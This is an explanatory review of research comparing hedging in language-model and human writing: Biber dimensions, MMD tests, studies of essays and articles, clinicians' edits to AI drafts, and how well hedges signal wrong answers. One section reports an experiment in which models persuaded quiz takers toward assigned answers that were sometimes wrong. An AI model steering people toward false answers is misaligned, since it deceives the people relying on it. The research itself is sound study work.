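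The rates also do not measure how much doubt the texts contain. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), the number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately (0.55) with how certain people judged the sentence to be. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt but contains no hedges from the list.

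### Biber's features and dimensions

Instead of counting hedges alone, Biber's 1988 method describes a text by 67 grammatical and lexical features, such as past-tense verbs, nouns and contractions. Software can now count them automatically. Brown and Reinhart (2024), in *Aggregate Counts of Linguistic Features*, document a package that gives most of them as rates per 1,000 words. Several of the features concern how firmly a writer makes a claim:

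| Feature | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Hedges | "maybe", "almost", "something like" |
| Downtoners | "barely", "nearly", "slightly" |
| Amplifiers | "absolutely", "extremely", "perfectly" |
| Emphatics | "really", "for sure", "a lot" |
| Possibility modals | "can", "may", "might", "could" |

Biber's category of "hedges" is much narrower than the usual sense of the term. Biber excludes "perhaps" and "probably" from it, and counts "may" as a possibility modal, along with every use of "can".

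Biber then looked for features that tend to rise and fall together across texts and combined them into dimensions. One dimension runs from involved writing, which is personal and interactive, to informational writing, which packs in facts. Another separates narrative from other texts. *Conversation and speech in American English*, a worked case study from Lancaster University, explains how to calculate a text's score on a dimension. Each feature's rate is first put on a common scale:

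$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature's rate in the text, $\mu_i$ is its average rate across all the texts, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate varies between texts. The score adds up the features at one end of the dimension ($P$) and subtracts those at the other end ($N$):

$$D = \sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{j \in N} z_j$$

Hedges, possibility modals, amplifiers and emphatics are on the involved side of the involved–informational dimension, along with contractions and "you", because people use all of them a lot in conversation. Nouns, prepositions and long words are on the informational side.

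As a result, the score doesn't measure how tentative a text is. A text with hedges one standard deviation above average and emphatics one below gets the same score as an otherwise similar text with the reverse, although the first sounds much less sure. The closest dimension to a measure of doubt is a seventh, "academic hedging", which consists only of "seem" and "appear". Recent comparisons of models with people have mostly used the first six.

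### Building a fair norm

A reference corpus is the collection of human texts that model output is compared with. The texts should date from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because later "human" texts may be partly machine-written. They shouldn't be much older either, because the amount of hedging can change over time, as its large fall in *Science* shows.

The human and model texts also need to match in topic, length, purpose and audience. A model's advice to a patient should be compared with a doctor's advice to a patient, not with a research article on the same disease, which has different readers and a different purpose. Excerpts should be the same length and come from the same part of the text, because openings, discussions and conclusions can differ in how much hedging they contain. The writers' language background may matter too. In one study that Thelwall reviews,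 native English speakers hedged more than native Vietnamese speakers in foreign-studies journals.

To get comparable text from the model, researchers can give it the start of a human text to continue, or describe the situation and let it write from scratch.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of British texts from many genres, told most of the models to continue in the same style, and compared the results with what the human authors had written next. Reinhart and colleagues (2025) also used continuations.

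People don't write uniformly from start to finish, so Milička and colleagues scaled each difference by how much the two parts of the human texts differed from each other:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}(i_d)}$$

The numerator is the average difference between the human and model continuations on dimension $d$. The denominator is the standard error of the average difference between the two human parts, which measures how uncertain that average is. Dividing by it keeps dimensions on which people vary a lot from dominating the comparison. But the standard error shrinks as researchers add texts, so even a small difference can produce a large score if it is measured precisely.

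Most models moved towards informational writing, but some came very close to the human style. The closest was the base version of Llama 3.1, which was pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Overall, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other.

If the opening 500 words contain plenty of hedges, the model can copy them. A good continuation is therefore evidence that the model can imitate a style it has just seen, but much weaker evidence of how it would write for someone who simply asks for a news report. A prompt that describes the situation instead gives the model no human hedging to copy, so it is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

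Both approaches can leave the model with nothing to be unsure about, which is a particular problem when comparing hedging. Milička and colleagues told the models that their text didn't need to be factually correct. A later study, which described the situation instead, allowed the model to add names and other facts to news reports. A journalist who isn't sure how many people attended a protest may write "around 200", but a model inventing the protest can pick any number. A fair comparison of hedging would also give the model the same information the human writer had.

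### Measuring the whole difference

That later study was by Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They compared model and human writing in five registers, which are varieties of language tied to particular situations:

- Recorded conversations from Britain
- Introductions to research papers on language technology
- How-to articles from wikiHow
- Short stories from an online forum
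- BBC news reports

All the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release. For each one, the researchers turned details such as a paper's title and abstract into a prompt, and seven open models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families wrote their own versions. They cut the human and model texts to about 400 words to compare similar stretches of writing.

They turned each text into a list of its 67 Biber features and used Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) to compare the human and model collections. The squared distance is:

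$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{HH} + \bar{k}_{MM} - 2\,\bar{k}_{HM}$$

Here $k$ measures how similar two texts are, from near 0 for very different texts to 1 for texts with identical feature lists. $\bar{k}_{HH}$ is the average of $k$ over all pairs of human texts, $\bar{k}_{MM}$ over all pairs of model texts, and $\bar{k}_{HM}$ over all pairs with one text of each kind. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the two groups follow the same patterns, the result is close to 0.

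Suppose, with invented numbers, that human texts have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, model texts have an average of 0.70, and the average between the two groups is 0.55. The squared distance between the groups is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20.

Even two sets of human texts differ slightly, so Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of 600 human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. The upper limit of the 95% range of these distances was about 0.0025 in every register. If a model's distance from human texts is above that limit, it differs from them more than two human samples normally differ from each other.

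Every model fell outside the human range in every register. Showing the models up to three human examples sometimes brought them closer, but never into that range. A Qwen model was closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus was closest in research papers and how-to articles. Model size didn't determine the ranking. Conversation was much harder to match than how-to writing.

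With 600 texts on each side, even a slight difference could show up, so a model can fall outside the human range without its writing being obviously odd. But Nieth and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the same features to identify individual texts as human- or machine-written. Within each register, the classifiers were right at least 92% of the time, which suggests the differences are substantial. All seven models have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models of 2026.

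None of this shows that the models hedge more or less than people. Hedges are one of 67 features, so a model could hedge exactly as often as people and still be far from human writing because of the other features. Most of the differences that Nieth and colleagues describe don't involve hedging. The models generally used longer words, more nouns such as "adjustment" and fewer past-tense verbs. In conversation they were also less involved than people, but hedges are only one of the 23 features on the involved side of that dimension, so other features could be the cause.

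### Comparing a hedging rate with the right norm

Researchers need to compare human and model hedging rates within one register, using the same word list, to find out whether a model's hedging is unusual. In an invented example, a model might average 13 hedges per 1,000 words in both research articles and news reports.

| | Research articles | News reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human average per 1,000 words | 14 | 4 |
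| Standard deviation between human texts | 4 | 2 |
| Model average per 1,000 words | 13 | 13 |
| Model's distance from the human average | 0.25 standard deviations below | 4.5 standard deviations above |

The model hedges at the same rate in research articles and news. That rate is normal for research articles, but in news it is more than three times the human average and well above what most journalists would write.

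Mixing the registers would hide this. If half the words in the human collection came from articles and half from news, its average would be 9 hedges per 1,000 words. The model would then appear to hedge 44% more than people do, a figure that is wrong for the articles and far too low for the news.

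## Do language models hedge more or less than people?

Language models hedge less than people in some studies and more in others. In argumentative essays, ChatGPT hedged less than British students, while in linguistics articles it hedged more than human writers. The published comparisons suggest that models tend to hedge less than people when they have to argue for one side, and more in academic or explanatory writing. The evidence is thin, because most of the studies are small and they differ in almost everything, from the prompt to the list of words counted as hedges.

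### Essays

*Hedges and Boosters in AI and Human Writing* (Shalevska, 2024) compared 100 essays by GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with 100 human essays. The model relied on a few hedges, such as "may", and never used boosters like "clearly" or "certainly". The human writers used both more often and with more variety. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models do use boosters, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

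Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, also found significantly fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays than in those of British university students. They matched the two groups better than most researchers have. According to Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, each group contained 145 argumentative essays, averaging just over 500 words, on the same topics, such as boxing and the lottery. Jiang and Hyland prompted ChatGPT to write persuasively, as a "competent university-student writer".

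That instruction may have discouraged hedging, because persuasive writers often try to sound sure. But such writers should also use more boosters, and ChatGPT used fewer. Hyland describes the essays as impersonal, with little sense of an author behind them, which fits the drop in both hedges and boosters better than extra confidence does.

Hedging also depends on the kind of essay. *Writing with a Reader in Mind* (Bagni, 2025) compared 58 exam essays that Italian students wrote in English with 12 essays by ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The models received only the essay title and a target length of about 200 words. The table gives hedges per 1,000 words, with the number of hedges in brackets.

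| Essay type | Models | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare and contrast | 11.2 (10) | 2.4 (11) |
| Argument | 5.9 (5) | 11.4 (53) |
| Discussion | 14.9 (14) | 8.1 (34) |
| All essays | 10.8 (29) | 7.3 (98) |

Overall, the models hedged 48% more than the students, but in argument essays they hedged about half as much. Bagni suggests that they hedged less there because they agreed with the titles, and three of the four argument essays openly express agreement. Jiang and Hyland found a difference in the same direction for argumentative essays. However, the models' four argument essays contain only five hedges in total, and five more would have closed the gap.

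The students are also an unusual baseline for human writing. Their English was at an intermediate level, and their teacher had told them to ignore textbook advice about impersonal style. Bagni also excluded 16 other essays that looked partly machine-written, in part because of their polished academic English. This may have removed some students who wrote formally without machine help.

### Research articles and abstracts

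Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, compared 100 articles from two journals with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT used 3.43 hedges per 1,000 words, 67% more than the human authors' 2.06. The booster rates were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.90.

The human rate is suspiciously low. In a study of 240 research articles, Hyland counted 18.0 hedges per 1,000 words in applied linguistics, almost nine times Pham's figure. Pham also found only about 12 references to outside sources per human article, although articles of that length (7,300 words on average) usually cite dozens. Pham's search probably covered only some of the relevant words. If people use a wider range of hedges than ChatGPT, as they did in Shalevska's essays, a short list misses a larger share of theirs and makes ChatGPT look more cautious by comparison.

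ChatGPT's articles were also less than half the 5,000 words Pham asked for and had no real data behind them, so they may have had less to say about methods, where human authors hedge less than elsewhere. Some of ChatGPT's hedging is also routine. In "Future research might explore more disciplines", a line from one of its articles, "might" softens a suggestion and doesn't express doubt about any finding.

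*A Genre-Based Comparison of Chat-GPT-Generated Abstracts Versus Human-Authored Abstracts* (El-Dakhs, Afzaal and Siyanova-Chanturia, 2026) compared 160 applied linguistics abstracts written by ChatGPT with 160 written by people. ChatGPT overused both hedging and boosting verbs and tended to overemphasise findings and conclusions, so the extra hedges didn't make its abstracts more cautious overall.

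This is hard to reconcile with *SciZoom*, which found that hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell as language models came into use, by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR, both major conferences. If ChatGPT adds hedges to the abstracts it writes, its spread should have raised the rate. Perhaps models add hedges when they write from scratch and cut them when they polish an author's draft, but neither study tests this.

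Some hedging may also have shifted to different words. In the same abstracts, uses of the phrase "existing methods often" rose 10.3-fold, while the number of abstracts rose only 1.68-fold. "Often" is on Hyland's list of hedges, but it isn't one of the ten words that *SciZoom* counted.

### Live conversation

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), human persuaders used hedging terms about 40% more often than the models did. The persuaders chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could win a bonus for success. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3.

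In the statistical analysis, Claude used about 6 fewer hedges per 1,000 words than the human persuaders, which implies rates of roughly 15 for Claude and 21 for the humans. But Claude wrote much more, averaging 70 words per question compared with 14. At those rates, a quiz taker would have seen about one hedge per question from Claude and about one every three questions from a person.

Liu and colleagues used a version of Hyland's list that leaves out "I think", one of the most common ways to hedge in conversation, and they didn't check the matches in context. The models used more strengthening words like "absolutely" and "completely" than people did. Neither of the study's two lists of strengthening words included "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published sample chats, so the models were probably even more emphatic than the counts suggest.

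The persuaders knew the correct answer to most questions, so their hedges are little evidence of real doubt. Hedging also didn't predict whether quiz takers followed the advice, so it doesn't explain why they followed Claude's 67.5% of the time and people's only 59.9%.

*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction when Llama, an open model from Meta, wrote the facilitator's turns. The human turns contained 116 hedges, compared with 94 in Llama's. The formal test counted a few empathy words along with the hedges, and at least half the turns in each group contained neither. This result doesn't fit the pattern, because a facilitator doesn't normally argue for one side.

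### Why the comparisons disagree

The table sets the seven comparisons side by side.

| Study | Model and task | Human writers | What counted as a hedge | Model's hedging compared with people's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shalevska | GPT-3.5, essays on 100 topics | Authors of sample essays | Words such as "may" | Less, with a narrower range |
| Jiang and Hyland | ChatGPT, persuasive essays | British students | Hyland's 2005 framework | Significantly less |
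| Bagni | ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek-V3, essays from a title alone | Italian students writing in English | Hyland's framework, with matches checked by hand | 48% more overall, 48% less in argument essays |
| Pham | ChatGPT, linguistics articles from a topic | Journal authors | Hyland's framework | 67% more |
| El-Dakhs and colleagues | ChatGPT, abstracts in applied linguistics | Authors of research abstracts | Hedging verbs | More |
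| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, persuading quiz takers | Paid participants in the US | Hyland's list, with matches unchecked | About 29% less (people hedged 40% more) |
| *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* | Llama, facilitating meetings | Human facilitators | A dictionary of hedges and empathy words | Slightly less |

Differences in task explain the results better than differences between models. ChatGPT hedges less than people in persuasive essays and more in research articles. In Bagni's study, each of the two models hedged more than people in one type of essay and less in another. That is the only study here that varies the task while keeping the models, prompt style and word list the same, but it is also the smallest.

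The human groups differ just as much. They range from intermediate learners of English to journal authors, and these groups would hedge at different rates even on the same topic. A model with one fixed style could easily hedge more than one group and less than another.

OpenAI has replaced the model behind the name "ChatGPT" many times, and Pham doesn't name the version. None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026. A better test would give several current models the same topics, ask them once to argue and once to explain, and apply one checked list of hedging words to their answers and to human texts written for the same purposes.

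### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), later published in PNAS, Reinhart and colleagues studied when in training a model's style moves away from human writing. They tested versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Some of the Llama models were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had also gone through instruction tuning. Each model received 500 words of a human text and wrote the next 500. The texts included TV scripts and academic articles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI*.

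The researchers then counted 66 of Biber's features. The instruction-tuned models differed more from people than the base models did, and larger models also showed these differences. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models used present participle clauses (such as "leaning on the rail" in "Anna, leaning on the rail, watched the boats") two to five times as often as people. They used nouns like "justification" 1.5 to 2 times as often. A classifier using only the features correctly identified whether a human or a particular one of the six models had written a text 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

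These main results don't concern hedging. In a set of slides, Reinhart (2025) describes the models' style as dense and formal. Dense, formal human writing tends to have few of Biber's hedges, such as "maybe" and "almost", so instruction-tuned models might use few of them too. But Biber's category leaves out "probably" and "may", which models could use more often than people do.

The study makes it unlikely that models write differently from people just because they can't imitate them. The base models had learned from human text and stayed closer to it, as the base version of Llama 3.1 did in Milička and colleagues' comparison. The style of later versions can also change with more training. *LLM style*, Reinhart's reading notes on the subject, reports that Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) sharply reduced the differences between models' tweets and human ones by training the models further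 on a collection of tweets. Researchers could therefore get different hedging rates from the same family of models, depending on which version they test.

### What clinicians change in AI drafts

Editing allows a closer comparison, because the human writer starts from the model's text. Zhou and colleagues studied 62,811 sections of outpatient medical notes that two commercial systems had drafted from recorded conversations and clinicians had then corrected. In the passages that clinicians reworded, the number of hedging terms rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381.

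That looks like strong evidence that the drafts hedged too little, but the reworded passages also got longer. They grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Dividing the hedging terms by the total number of words gives a very different picture:

| Text | Hedging terms | Per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wording that clinicians replaced | 6,990 | 29.3 |
| Clinicians' replacement wording | 10,381 | 30.3 |
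| New text that clinicians inserted | 77,981 | 30.9 |

The hedging rates are almost the same. In the 9,891 sections with at least one hedging term before or after editing, the rate fell slightly, from about 55 to 53 terms per 1,000 words. These rates are high partly because the list of hedging terms includes "or" and "if".

In the 6,568 sections where clinicians changed hedging terms, 52% of the changes made the text less certain overall and 38% made it more certain. The most common substitution, made 71 times, replaced "likely" with "possibly". This makes the diagnosis sound much less probable but leaves the number of hedges the same, so a word count would miss it.

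The drafts therefore seem to have been a little too confident in the places where clinicians changed the hedging. About 90% of the sections had no such change. Dermatologists' edits tended to make the text less certain, while endocrinologists' edits tended to make it more certain. Some of the added doubt could come from information the system didn't have, such as test results that nobody mentioned during the visit, and not from a more cautious style.

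### Similar totals, different hedges

Even when a model and a person hedge equally often, their hedges can convey different information. For example, "The tumour may respond, judging by the biopsy results" shows what the doubt is based on, while "The question is deeply nuanced" sounds modest but gives no reason for doubt.

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to count the two kinds separately. The study used 75 essays by experts, from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and 75 by non-experts, from Medium and *Real Life Magazine*. All date from before ChatGPT's release. Four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) wrote another 75 essays on questions taken from the experts' topics.

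A language model then labelled the markers in each sentence. "Genuine" markers, like "probably" or "according to", tie a claim to evidence or indicate its strength. "Performed hesitancy" covers vague appeals to complexity and remarks such as "It depends on how one defines causation" when no definition follows. The first two rows of the table are Bakhshi's rates per sentence, and the other two are calculated from them.

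| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine markers | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Both together | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |
| Performed hesitancy as a share of both | 17% | 24% | 32% |

The models' total for all markers is within 5% of the experts'. But performed hesitancy is twice as common in the models' essays as in either group of human essays. The total also includes words that strengthen a claim rather than hedge it, because "must", "certainly" and "clearly" count as genuine markers.

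To summarise the balance between the two kinds, Bakhshi uses a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{g}{p + 1}$$

Here $g$ is the number of genuine markers per sentence and $p$ is the number of performed ones. The added 1 avoids division by zero when a text has no performed markers. Models score 0.217, between experts at 0.267 and non-experts at 0.172.

That ranking is misleading. Because $p$ is so small, the bottom of the fraction is always close to 1 (1.057 for experts and 1.114 for models), and the score is little more than the rate of genuine markers. Doubling performed hesitancy from the experts' rate to the models' rate lowers the score by only about 5%. Without the added 1, the group averages give these results:

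| | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio with the added 1 | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Genuine divided by performed | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The models now come last. Dividing group averages isn't the same as averaging a ratio for each essay, but the shares in the earlier table give the same order without an added 1.

The added 1 also makes the paper's rule for interpreting the score wrong. Bakhshi treats a value above 1 as a sign that genuine markers outnumber performed ones, but experts use five times as many genuine markers as performed ones and still score 0.267. An essay would need more than one genuine marker per sentence to score above 1.

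The raw rates are better evidence than the ratio, but the prompt weakens them. The models were instructed to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human authors had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the request for honesty reduced performed hesitancy, which would make the real gap larger than the measured one. The request could just as easily have increased performed hesitancy, because a model that has to mention uncertainty in every essay will sometimes do so when it has little to say about it.

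The details fit that second explanation fairly well. Vague appeals to complexity averaged 7.3 per model essay and 4.6 per expert essay. The rest of the performed hesitancy consists of remarks like "It depends on how one defines causation", which are an easy way to follow an instruction to discuss uncertainty. The averages imply roughly 4.6 of these remarks per model essay but fewer than one per expert essay. The models also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 2.7% for experts. Running the same prompts without the instruction would show how much of the gap the instruction caused.

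The labels are uncertain too, because Bakhshi didn't check the labelling model against human annotators. The model also labelled these markers one sentence at a time. If an essay follows "It depends on how one defines causation" with two definitions in the next sentence, the remark is useful, but the model could easily label it as performed.

"Performed" may also imply more than the method can establish, because the label depends on the wording and doesn't show whether the model was unsure. A model could be unsure between two answers and write only that the issue is "nuanced", which would count as performed hedging. It could also write "probably" about something it gets right every time, and that would still count as genuine.

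## Are hedged answers wrong more often?

Hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, but a hedge is only a weak sign of error. Most wrong answers contain no hedge, and many hedged answers are right. Much of the evidence also comes from studies that told models to express doubt, rather than studies of how they hedge unprompted.

### Hedges nobody asked for

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) looked for unelicited hedges, which a model writes without being asked to state its confidence. They gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions from existing tests of general knowledge, medicine, law and common misconceptions, and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely". They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any answers.

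Each question had a clear version and an underspecified one. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the same correct answer. The second version doesn't identify the chief, so any answer to it was a guess about which chief was meant. About a third of the responses were refusals or requests for clarification. Of the remaining answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the clear questions.

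Two of the researchers labelled each answer as hedged (such as "I think" or "might"), assertive (such as "definitely") or somewhere in between. These counts are worked out from the published percentages:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Someone who looked up only the 200 hedged answers would catch 128 of the 518 mistakes, or about a quarter. Looking up 200 answers at random would catch about 89.

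The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a signal that is either present or absent, those two rates are enough to work out the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

Here $h$ is the share of answers with a hedge. The published figure, which uses all three labels, is 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It is slightly lower because the few assertive answers seem to have been wrong more often than expected, so the word "definitely" was not a sign that an answer was right.

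The score is low more because the models hedged so few wrong answers than because they hedged some right ones. Even if they had never hedged a right answer, the formula would give an AUROC of only 0.62.

Hedging was no better as a sign of guessing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to underspecified questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They also hedged more of their right answers when the question was underspecified (16.4% compared with 8.2%). The same formula gives an AUROC of 0.57 for clear questions and 0.55 for underspecified ones. Stating an assumption, such as "Assuming you mean Geronimo", would have told the user much more than "I think", but only 27 of the 471 answers to underspecified questions did this or pointed out that something was missing.

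The labels are the weakest part of the study. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the middle category, along with plain statements, so some answers treated as unhedged contain words that most linguists would call hedges. If answers with "likely" were often wrong, a broader definition of hedging would give a higher AUROC.

The two raters also agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.498. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on every one. This is weak evidence that the new scores are right, because the raters had also agreed closely on which answers were correct, even though both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The team later had to change 247 of those labels.

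The request to be concise may have discouraged hedging too, and the study included no commercial models. Still, the basic result doesn't depend much on details like these. Hedging was also more common on wrong answers in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences between questions and between language models.

Hedges may add little to what the rest of an answer shows about whether it is wrong. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict whether a language model's answer is wrong. Removing the hedges from every answer changed the program's AUROC by only 0.0015, and inserting extra ones lowered it by 0.0185. The program relied on how hard the question was for the model and on other features of the wording. A program that can recognise hard questions gains little from hedges that appear mostly on those questions, but a person who can't judge the difficulty may still learn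 something from them.

### How often each marker is right

Treating all hedges alike throws away information, because "I'm fairly certain" and "I'm not sure" express very different amounts of doubt. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured markers one at a time. They prompted seven models, including GPT-4o, to express their confidence in words, so these hedges were not spontaneous. They then calculated what they call marker confidence:

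$$\text{Conf}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|Q_W|}\sum_{q \in Q_W} \mathbb{I}\big(M(q)\big)$$

Here $W$ is a marker, $D$ is a set of questions, $M$ is a model, and $Q_W$ is the set of questions $M$ answered using $W$. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 are right, the marker confidence is 0.8. Despite its name, marker confidence measures accuracy. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses the model's internal confidence instead.

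Marker confidence allows for models using words differently from people. For example, a model might write "fairly certain" in answers that are right only half the time. Someone who knew this could adjust for it, as long as the figure stayed at 50% across subjects.

The accuracy of answers containing a given marker changes from one set of questions to another. Liu and colleagues used seven question sets, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and law. When they used a marker's past accuracy to predict its accuracy on new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 0.08. When they predicted its accuracy on a different set, the error was 0.18, slightly worse than asking the models to give their confidence as a percentage (0.17).

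The standard deviation of a marker's accuracy across question sets averaged 23% of its mean accuracy. For a marker that was right 70% of the time overall, that is about 16 percentage points. The variation was smallest for GPT-4o, at 16% of the mean, and largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 31%.

The order of the markers, ranked by how often the answers were right, also changed between sets of questions. If answers marked "fairly certain" are right more often than those marked "probably" in medicine, the same should be true in law. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order was always the same, and 0 would mean that the order in one set didn't help predict the order in another. The average was 0.21, and the best model reached only 0.37. The average was the same when the researchers counted only markers that appeared at least 100 times, instead of ten, so noise from rare markers probably doesn't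 explain the low correlation.

Much of the variation came from how hard the questions were. Marker confidence rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. If answers with a given marker are right 90% of the time, that may just be because the questions were easy.

One of the criticisms by Liu and colleagues is less convincing. They expected answers with some markers to be almost always wrong, and they count it as a failure that only 4 of 49 combinations of model and question set had a marker with accuracy below 10%. But most of the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, so if an answer had less than a 10% chance of being right, the model should have picked another option. A model that chose its answers this way would rarely have a marker with such low accuracy.

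The more accurate models also varied less between question sets. Across the seven models, the correlation between overall accuracy and this variation was −0.88. The sample is small, but the correlation gives some reason to expect better results from newer models.

### Hedges supplied from outside

A model's hedges can follow accuracy in the right order if something else decides how sure the model should sound. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built a system for answering questions from a list of supplied facts, some of them missing or deliberately wrong. The system writes its answers in four steps:

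1. The language model writes short notes on what it already knows about the question, in six separate runs.
2. A small separate network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, partly from how many of the six runs produced it.
3. The system turns the estimate into "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
4. The language model writes an answer that gives both what the supplied facts say and what it knows itself, with instructions to match the wording of the notes.

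The table shows how often the part about the model's own knowledge was right, grouped by the wording the model actually used.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B: answers | Right | Llama 3.1 8B: answers | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
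| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Both models were more accurate when they expressed more confidence, but 67% of Qwen's answers contained no hedge or statement of confidence. Those answers were much less accurate than the ones with "I am confident".

Ranking the four groups by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama, higher than that of the unelicited hedges in the study by Sadi and colleagues. For Qwen, most of the improvement comes from the phrase "I am confident". Its AUROC is 0.55 when answers are grouped only by whether they use a hedge.

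Pham Van and Tran left both language models unchanged, so neither had learned to hedge. They trained the small network, using notes on 1,000 questions with known answers. They also trained a second program, which picks a single final answer when a task needs one and has no effect on the hedges. The result shows that a model can express a level of confidence it is given, though Qwen often didn't. It is weak evidence about whether models hedge at the right times on their own.

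The small network told true notes from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Notes aren't answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the information in the network's estimates probably didn't reach the final wording. The hedges in the notes still affected the answers. When the researchers labelled every note "I am confident", the system's score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama.

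### What people take the words to mean

A hedge can separate riskier answers from safer ones without showing how much riskier they are. Readers who want to know that need to turn the words into probabilities. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, tried to standardise the conversion in the 1960s. He called expressions of likelihood "words of estimative probability" and proposed, for example, that "probable" should mean about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%.

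Researchers now usually take the numerical values for hedging expressions from surveys of ordinary readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a meta-analysis that gives average values for 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* includes a prompt that gives the model a fixed scale, with "almost certain" at 0.92, "likely" at 0.71 and "probable" at 0.68. The second decimal place is false precision, because people don't distinguish "likely" from "probable" that finely in conversation.

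Earlier studies compared the probabilities that models and people attach to words such as "probably". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English expressions but not for others. The models' estimates also diverged from people's when the prompt used gendered roles or a Chinese context. According to a later summary of *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), a model's prior beliefs about a statement bias the probability it attaches to an uncertainty phrase. For example, a model might read "probably" as a higher probability in a statement it thinks is true.

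Using a word correctly is a separate skill from interpreting it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, on choosing words for known probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions about an event such as a flood or a drug reaction. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another phrase for how certain the prediction was.

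The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same numbers again. But they often ranked phrases inconsistently, for example by using "likely" for a lower probability than one they had called "unlikely". They did considerably worse at describing how certain a prediction was. Giving them the key statistics, instead of having them work these out from the 100 numbers, didn't fix the problem, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words.

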